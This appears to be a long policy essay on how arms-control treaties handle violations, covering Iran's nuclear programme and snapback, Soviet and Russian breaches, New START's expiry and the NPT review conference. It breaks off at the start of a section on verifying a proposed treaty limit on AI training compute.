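In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, all at Natanz. For fifteen years, it could enrich only up to 3.67 percent and keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges (about 203 kilograms of uranium). Iran stopped enriching at Fordow, filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. Inspectors could also monitor its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops. The IAEA (2025) put the yearly cost of checking compliance at €10.4 million.

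American officials wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which they defined as the time the country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the deal extended it from two or three months to about a year.

A rough calculation reproduces these figures. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

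SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies this to 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, which contains the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It assumes that each first-generation centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year. The waste from each starting material has the enrichment level of the row above it, or 0.3 percent in the case of natural uranium.

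| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 147 kg | 290 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

Before the deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 working centrifuges, which could have made the material for a bomb in about two months. The deal let Iran keep only a quarter of the low-enriched uranium it would need for a bomb. It would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, bringing the total time to just under twelve months. The limit on the stockpile therefore mattered as well as the limit on centrifuges. These figures exclude the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges and build the bomb.

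Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was observing the deal's limits on enrichment. Under those limits, Iran would have needed a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, which was long enough for inspectors to notice a violation and for governments to argue about it. Critics objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles.

### How snapback reversed the veto

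Iran wanted the UN sanctions lifted, while Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. Under Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning unless all three allowed it.

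The snapback procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ends all its provisions ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Snapback also depended on other governments accepting that the state using it was entitled to do so. When the United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members refused to recognise the attempt.

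### The American exit and Iran's enrichment

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, aiming to force Iran into a stricter agreement. Iran's oil exports collapsed, but no such agreement followed. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year, then exceeded those on its stockpile and on enrichment in July 2019. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In February 2023 an American defence official told Congress that Iran could make the material for one bomb in about 12 days.

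Iran also cut back inspections in February 2021. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. From then on they could measure the uranium at declared plants but not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

China's delegate told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that the American withdrawal had caused the current deadlock, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). This is largely right about enrichment, since Iran broke the limits only after losing most of the benefits it had accepted them for. But the withdrawal did not force Iran to enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level no power reactor uses, and it does not explain Iran's other dispute with the IAEA.

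### The finding of June 2025

That dispute concerned old nuclear work that Iran had not declared. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA began asking about places named in it and in other intelligence. Inspectors found traces of processed uranium at several of them. Iran refused inspectors access to two sites for months before agreeing in August 2020 to let them in, according to Crisis Group. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 that called on Iran to cooperate.

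On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate with the IAEA over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns three sites: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to the agency, all three had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it to an unknown location. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline.

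The finding came before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, so Iran's alleged violations cannot all be consequences of the air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026, after the bombing. The IAEA's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" the finding and attributes it to the resolution adopted a year earlier.

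The finding was legally sound, but it did not show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. It mostly concerned old work and Iran's failure to explain it. The more urgent danger was the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Iran had declared. Making it broke the limits of the 2015 deal but not the safeguards agreement.

Iran responded to the resolution by announcing better centrifuges at Fordow and a new enrichment site, DW reported. Inspectors arranged to visit the new site, near Isfahan, the next day.

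### The strikes and what inspectors lost

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, before the visit could take place. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the bombing ended two days later. The attacks damaged seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including all three enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

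The IAEA Director General's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the strikes began, nearly 50 times what the 2015 deal allowed. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

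The agency no longer knows where this uranium is or how much survived. It has said it believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent material remain at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. If so, that site alone holds nearly enough for five bombs. Under the agency's standard, inspectors should check such material every month.

The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that they had delayed the programme by one to two years, while the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check either estimate. Under the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time was about a year, and inspectors could confirm this each month. After the strikes, Iran had far fewer working centrifuges but may still have had its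 uranium enriched to 60 percent. As the table shows, such material needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant could finish it. A plant with 500 first-generation centrifuges, a tenth of what the deal allowed, would need about seven weeks to enrich enough for one bomb.

Inspections partly resumed after the bombing, starting with the Bushehr power plant in August 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspecting all sites. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to Grossi's report that month, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2026). They had visited none of the damaged ones. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly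 enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell what they were doing.

By then, Iran had already cancelled the Cairo agreement. It did so on 20 November 2025, after the Board passed another resolution demanding cooperation. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) describes the vote as the trigger. The resolution might have pressured Iran into giving access, but it led Iran to end the only agreed route to it, though Iran had not let anyone into a bombed site while the agreement lasted.

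### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Britain's delegate later justified the decision by citing "significant non-performance" documented in over 60 IAEA reports, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

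On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia were in favour. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). Neither proposal got the nine votes it needed, so no Western government had to use its veto. The old sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

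Russia, China and Iran deny that snapback restored the UN sanctions. One objection, set out at the time by China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), is that the Europeans bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, which takes up to 35 days. The Europeans reply that they had started that procedure in January 2020 without result. Russia also argues that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, taking the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. That holds only if snapback had already failed. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored, and the resolution's text supports that position, because snapback required only a notification and 30 days without a contrary vote.

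But sanctions also need a committee and investigators, and snapback could restore these only formally. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records the American delegate's complaint in June 2026 that two members were blocking the committee's regular report. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although eleven members voted for it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Two years earlier, Russia had used its veto to end the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Snapback therefore let sanctions return despite a possible veto, but permanent members could still veto the monitoring, and states that consider the sanctions void do not intend to enforce them.

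The sanctions also did not bring inspectors back to the damaged sites. They may still restrict Iran's trade with countries that recognise them, but their separate effect is hard to measure because heavy American sanctions were already in force.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Technical talks were due to begin in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The strikes damaged the entrances to the enrichment plant at Natanz and, according to Iran, hit the Bushehr site several times. In response, Iran attacked neighbouring Gulf countries.

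Inspections stopped again. Inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in June and September, which is the least useful plant to inspect because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. They have never seen the enrichment site that Iran declared near Isfahan in June 2025, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

A truce during the spring and summer was fragile. In the week of the Board's September vote, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

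The two attacks also made future bargains harder. Both came during negotiations, so Iran has reason to doubt that negotiating or letting inspectors in will protect it. In Miller's inequality, this raises the chance of punishment even for a government that holds back. Supporters of the strikes can answer that Iran had been accumulating near-weapons-grade uranium while it negotiated.

### The report to the Security Council

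On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Support had grown from 19 votes in June 2025 to 21 in June 2026, which suggests that Iran lost some sympathy by refusing to cooperate, even though it had been attacked.

In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that safeguards obligations "are not optional" and that the Board must report non-compliance, as the IAEA's Statute requires. The Board had put this off in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026 to give Iran more time. A second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), added that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the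 damaged sites.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that American and Israeli attacks made safe access "materially impossible". In November Najafi said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim rather than the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The Foreign Ministry denied any non-compliance, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and politicises a technical matter.

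The legal objection is weak because the Board had made a finding and the Statute therefore required a report, regardless of the bombing or the dispute over snapback. The denial of non-compliance is also weak, since Iran had failed for years before the bombing to explain the uranium traces.

Iran has a stronger argument about the bombed sites. The Western statement deals with radiation and similar hazards, but Iran emphasises the danger of another air strike. An accurate report on where the surviving uranium is would also give Iran's enemies a list of targets, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. But a government that was moving the uranium to a secret weapons plant would make the same argument, and inspectors cannot tell from outside whether the motive is fear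 of attack or concealment.

Safeguards agreements have no exception for states under attack, and Grossi told Iran in February that cooperation could not depend on the removal of threats. In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By November Grossi was recommending "technical and gradual measures" to get inspectors back, while *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported Iran's position that even discussions had to wait until the American threats stopped.

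The Security Council discussed the report in late October. Russia rejected the meeting's legality, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026). By early December the Council had taken no action, which was very different from its response to the first referral.

| Step | First referral | Second referral |
|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
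| Board reports to the Council | 4 February 2006, after 133 days | 9 September 2026, after 454 days |
| Council makes a binding demand | 31 July 2006 | None by early December 2026 |
| Council imposes sanctions in response | 23 December 2006, 455 days after the finding | None by early December 2026 |

The Board took as long to send its second report as it and the Council had taken, twenty years earlier, to get from a finding to sanctions. This delay probably made little difference to the outcome. Russia and China had been willing to punish Iran in 2006 but no longer were in 2025, so a prompt report would most likely have met the same vetoes.

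### Iran's membership of the NPT

In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Parliament debated the idea in November. On 23 November the head of its national security committee said parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper. The leaders had not decided, and Iran remains a party in December 2026. Because withdrawal requires three months' notice, Iran could not lawfully leave before March 2027.

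Iran would gain little practical freedom by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspectors are already absent from every important site. Leaving would also look like a decision to build a bomb and could bring another attack. By staying, Iran can still use the threat of withdrawal in negotiations. If it did leave, governments that accept the restored Security Council resolutions would still consider it obliged to stop enriching uranium.

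## What a violation does to the treaty and its other members

Many people assume that if one member of a treaty cheats and goes unpunished, the others will stop keeping their own promises and the treaty will collapse. A rival that feels threatened by the violator's new weapon may build the same weapon. States that do not feel threatened may still conclude that cheating is safe. The injured government may pull out of the treaty, which frees the violator from any limits it was still observing. Legislators may also refuse to approve a new treaty with a government that broke the last one.

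Miller's inequality shows when an unpunished violation should change other governments' decisions. In the earlier example, where sanctions would cost a government 10, the threat deterred any government that valued the bomb at less than 7. If an unpunished violation elsewhere lowers the expected chance of sanctions for building a bomb from 80 percent to 50, the threshold falls to 4. Only governments that value the bomb at between 4 and 7 would then change their decision. If there are none, no government imitates the violator, but the deterrent is much weaker and could fail later if some government came to want the bomb more.

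### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States discovered the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in the summer of 1983. Its receiver building grew to about 82 metres high and 150 metres long, according to NIPP, so the Soviet Union could not have hidden it from satellites. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because large radars deep inside the country could guide a nationwide missile defence and took longer to build than any other part of one.

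Soviet officials said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, though its location and direction suited that purpose badly. American agencies all thought it was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main purpose was to close the last gap in the Soviet warning network, while Pentagon officials thought the site was ideal for directing a missile defence. Former Soviet officials later said that the lawful alternative, near Norilsk, was on permafrost and would have been expensive to build on. They said Moscow knew the radar broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a technicality.

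The two governments argued for six years, at first in the treaty's consultative commission and from 1985 between ministers and presidents. The Soviet Union offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and England. In 1988 it offered to remove the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected each offer and insisted that only the foundations of the two main buildings could remain. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister publicly called the radar a "clear violation".

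Arms control continued during the dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and the US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 while the radar was still standing. But the United States held back agreements on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union gave way, and the two sides signed START in 1991.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use this history to argue that cheating need not end a treaty or prevent new ones. The Krasnoyarsk case supports this argument well. Their claim that Soviet violations did not bring down SALT II is less convincing, because the Senate never ratified that agreement and President Reagan cited Soviet violations in 1986 when he announced that the United States would no longer observe its limits.

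### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But it allowed a government to test a missile with such a range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 cruise missile to more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

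The United States accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, by which time Russia had deployed it. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. It later admitted that the 9M729 existed but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly because it said the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

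Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, when both sides thought they had eliminated this class of missile. NIPP treats this as a mistake for later negotiators to avoid. But even inspectors would have struggled to tell a missile's range from its appearance. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a missile container, but the United States said the display proved nothing. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

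The United States tried meetings, sanctions on two Russian companies and research on a missile of its own. In December 2018 the NATO allies declared Russia in violation, and the United States gave it 60 days to comply. Russia did not, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

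This was the outcome Iklé had warned about in 1961. Russia kept the missile it had built illegally and could now build more openly. The United States was also free to build such missiles again, which mattered more in Asia than in Europe because China had many of its own and had never been bound by the treaty. President Trump had mentioned China when he announced that the United States would leave the treaty, so the violation may not have been his only reason. In August 2025 Russia also dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

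### Why the Soviet Union gave way and Russia did not

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Could others see the breach? | Yes, from satellites | Only by tracking flight tests |
| State of the project | Unfinished | Tested and deployed |
| Violator's view of the treaty | Wanted to keep it | Had complained about it for years |
| American demand | Complete dismantlement | Destruction of the missiles and launchers |
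| American allies | Doubted that the breach was serious | Publicly agreed with Washington |
| Result | Soviet Union gave way after six years | United States left after five years |

NIPP credits American persistence for the success at Krasnoyarsk, though it admits that the Soviet Union might have resisted longer without Gorbachev. It also argues that bilateral treaties are easier to enforce because the injured party does not need to persuade anyone else. Neither explanation shows why enforcement succeeded at Krasnoyarsk but failed with the INF Treaty. That treaty was also bilateral, and the United States pressed Russia for five years with more support from its allies than it had over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

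What the violator stood to lose explains the difference better. The ABM Treaty restricted the missile defences that Reagan wanted to build, and the Soviet Union was so anxious to preserve it that Gorbachev offered to trade the radar for a promise not to withdraw. He also wanted START. Russia, by contrast, had complained since the 2000s that the INF Treaty barred it from having missiles that China, Iran and other countries near its borders were building. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the surplus that Russia put at risk by cheating was close to zero, so the threat to end the treaty had little effect.

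The growing value of agreements with Washington best explains why Gorbachev yielded on the radar in 1989. The radar was also easier to give up because it was unfinished, and harder to deny because it was visible, but both had been equally true in 1984, when the Soviet Union refused to discuss removing it, so neither fact can explain the timing. Two cases are still too few to separate the effect of the agreements' value from that of the general improvement in relations.

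### New START

The New START treaty entered into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation and would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid.

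Russia stopped sending data about its forces. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior diplomat said this included notices of missile tests. Russia then clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in return but did not leave the treaty.

The limits mostly survived the suspension. American reports afterward found no large-scale activity above them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times in 2024. Without inspections, the United States had to judge this from its own intelligence. If the injured party had to withdraw after every serious breach, the limits would have ended three years earlier.

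New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used in 2021. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty. American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal.

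Russian cheating played some part in this. In 2023, members of the House Armed Services Committee called the 2021 extension naive because Russia could not be trusted. But the administration's main objections would have applied even if Russia had complied perfectly. The 2021 extension had also gone ahead less than two years after the missile violation ended the INF Treaty.

The remaining limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons are informal. Russia's foreign minister said in February 2026 that his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. No inspector can check either side. Both have spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles, so the Federation of American Scientists estimates that each deployed arsenal could nearly double, though it thinks a maximum build-up highly unlikely. The United States could load nuclear weapons onto its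 bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads across its submarine force would take many months. Multilateral treaties still ban nuclear weapons in orbit and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they do not cap the number of warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January, of which 4,012 were deployed.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, President Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. Putin said the declaration contained no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and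 Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). In early December, no negotiations were under way on a successor to New START (the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)).

### Did anyone imitate Syria or North Korea?

A treaty between two states ends when one leaves, while a treaty with nearly 200 members can survive a departure. But in the larger treaty, many more governments see what happens to a violator. Egel and Vaynman argue that few of them follow the violator's example. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other states to use chemical weapons, and North Korea's exit from the NPT did not lead many others to seek nuclear weapons. They think that naming violators and making a serious effort to enforce the rules shows that a treaty is working.

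The observation about North Korea has held up. No NPT member is known to have started a nuclear weapons programme in response to its withdrawal in 2003, and Libya gave up its programme later that year. The record on chemical weapons is a little worse than when they wrote. Russia has been accused of using them in Ukraine, and in May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used them the year before, which Sudan denied. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is still far from widespread violation, and nobody has shown that Assad's example influenced either government.

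It is harder to know why so few states imitated them. Most armies have little use for nerve gas, which is unreliable against protected troops, and most governments do not want a nuclear bomb enough to pay for one, so they would have held back even if enforcement had been hopeless. North Korea's cheating did not go unpunished either, since the country has lived under heavy sanctions for years. A government that looked at it in 2018 would have seen that a determined state could get the bomb, but also that sanctions would do that state great harm.

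Egel and Vaynman's stronger argument for staying in a treaty after a violation is that the treaty can still provide its members with information. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Russia restricted some flights, but the treaty still gave the United States images that it could show other governments during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine without exposing its intelligence sources. The United States lost this source of images when it left in 2020 over the Russian violations. Russia left the following year.

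### Does the NPT restrain its members?

A violation can weaken a treaty's influence on other members only if the treaty was already influencing them. Countries in the NPT seek nuclear weapons much less often than countries outside it, but this could be because governments that wanted a bomb did not join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom illustrated the same problem with orchestras that play well because they choose easy music.

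In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether NPT membership still made a difference after accounting for how willing each government was to make treaty commitments. They estimated this willingness from countries' records of joining treaties, much as political scientists estimate a legislator's views from votes. NPT members were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up across different versions of the analysis.

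Sceptics doubt that such adjustments can capture what a government privately wants. A country may willingly sign treaties on trade, human rights and the environment but refuse the NPT because it wants a bomb. India is a likely example. There are also few non-members left for comparison, because almost every country has now joined. The political scientist Richard Betts had earlier put the objection more simply when he asked defenders of the treaty to name one country that would have sought the bomb but held back because of it, and he could not think of any himself.

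Betts's challenge is too demanding, because a treaty may work by making a programme slower, riskier or harder to defend in a cabinet meeting, without leaving a record of any decisive moment. The statistics do not settle the matter either, because they cannot easily separate the treaty's effect from that of the American sanctions laws of the same decade, which Miller emphasises. Membership probably restrains some governments, but nobody has measured well by how much. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the average effect of membership but did not test whether it shrinks when another member cheats, so their result cannot show that violations are harmless.

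### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet every five years to review how it is working, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without one. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that it was the third conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before.

The main dispute at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping language about Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not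 to put the text to the members. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The 11th review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage and said the conference might have lost its relevance, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). But Iran's violations do not explain every such failure. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that it had occupied. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes.

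Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Other members therefore have a grievance unrelated to Iran, because the nuclear powers promised to negotiate as part of the original bargain.

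The members' failure to adopt the final draft did not change their legal obligations, and delegates generally expressed support for the treaty. The consensus rule's effect on the text is more worrying. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was cut in the last round, apparently because Russia objected, so even if the draft had been adopted, it would not have mentioned the only country to leave the treaty and build a bomb. The next conference is in 2031.

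### Nuclear talk among American allies

Some of the countries now discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons are American allies with clean records. In South Korea, opinion polls regularly find about 70 percent or more of the public in favour. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, then reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT that April in return for a larger role in American nuclear planning. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected the idea. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons. In December 2025, an official in the Japanese prime minister's office said that Japan should have them, and the government replied that its policy had not changed.

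South Korea fits the prediction that neighbours will arm in self-defence, though with a delay of two decades. It did not immediately imitate North Korea's withdrawal because it could rely on American protection. As the North built missiles that could reach American cities, more South Koreans began to doubt that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. Egel and Vaynman are right that there was no rush to follow North Korea, but in this case the alliance probably did more to prevent one than the treaty's enforcement did.

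Poland's leaders have different reasons, because they worry about Russian aggression and about whether Washington would defend them. The NPT allows Russia to have nuclear weapons, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though illegal, did not involve acquiring a forbidden weapon. Perfect compliance with the NPT by every other member would therefore do little to reassure them. Several European governments are seeking more protection from allied nuclear forces rather than a bomb of their own, and at the Review Conference they defended such arrangements as compatible with the treaty.

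### Leaving the landmine ban

A treaty can also lose members when none of them has cheated. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines and requires members to destroy their stocks. Russia never joined. After it laid huge numbers of mines during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of its neighbours decided they could no longer safely give up a weapon that Russia was free to use.

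Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The convention requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They had kept the rules as members and followed the procedure for leaving. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The text does not provide for suspension, and other members objected.

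Better inspections or harsher penalties would not have kept the five countries in, because there was no violation to detect or punish. The convention required countries on Russia's border to disarm while Russia, which had not joined, did not. They accepted this only as long as they thought an invasion unlikely. The threat was not the only factor, though, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed.

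## Whether cheating on a limit on AI computing power would be seen in time

No treaty limits the computing power used to train AI, so there is no record of violations to study. The evidence comes from draft agreements, estimates of where the world's AI chips are, and calculations of how quickly those chips could complete a forbidden training run.

### What an agreement would limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training,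 the computation that sets a model's internal parameters and so determines what it can do.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models are free to download, so nobody could recall them, but governments could still try to stop people from greatly improving them.

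Inspectors cannot measure FLOP from outside a building, so the draft also restricts where chips may be. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Members would have 120 days to find these groups and bring them into declared sites, and would then update their lists at least every 90 days.

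These limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals would ban only runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

### Three tasks for inspectors

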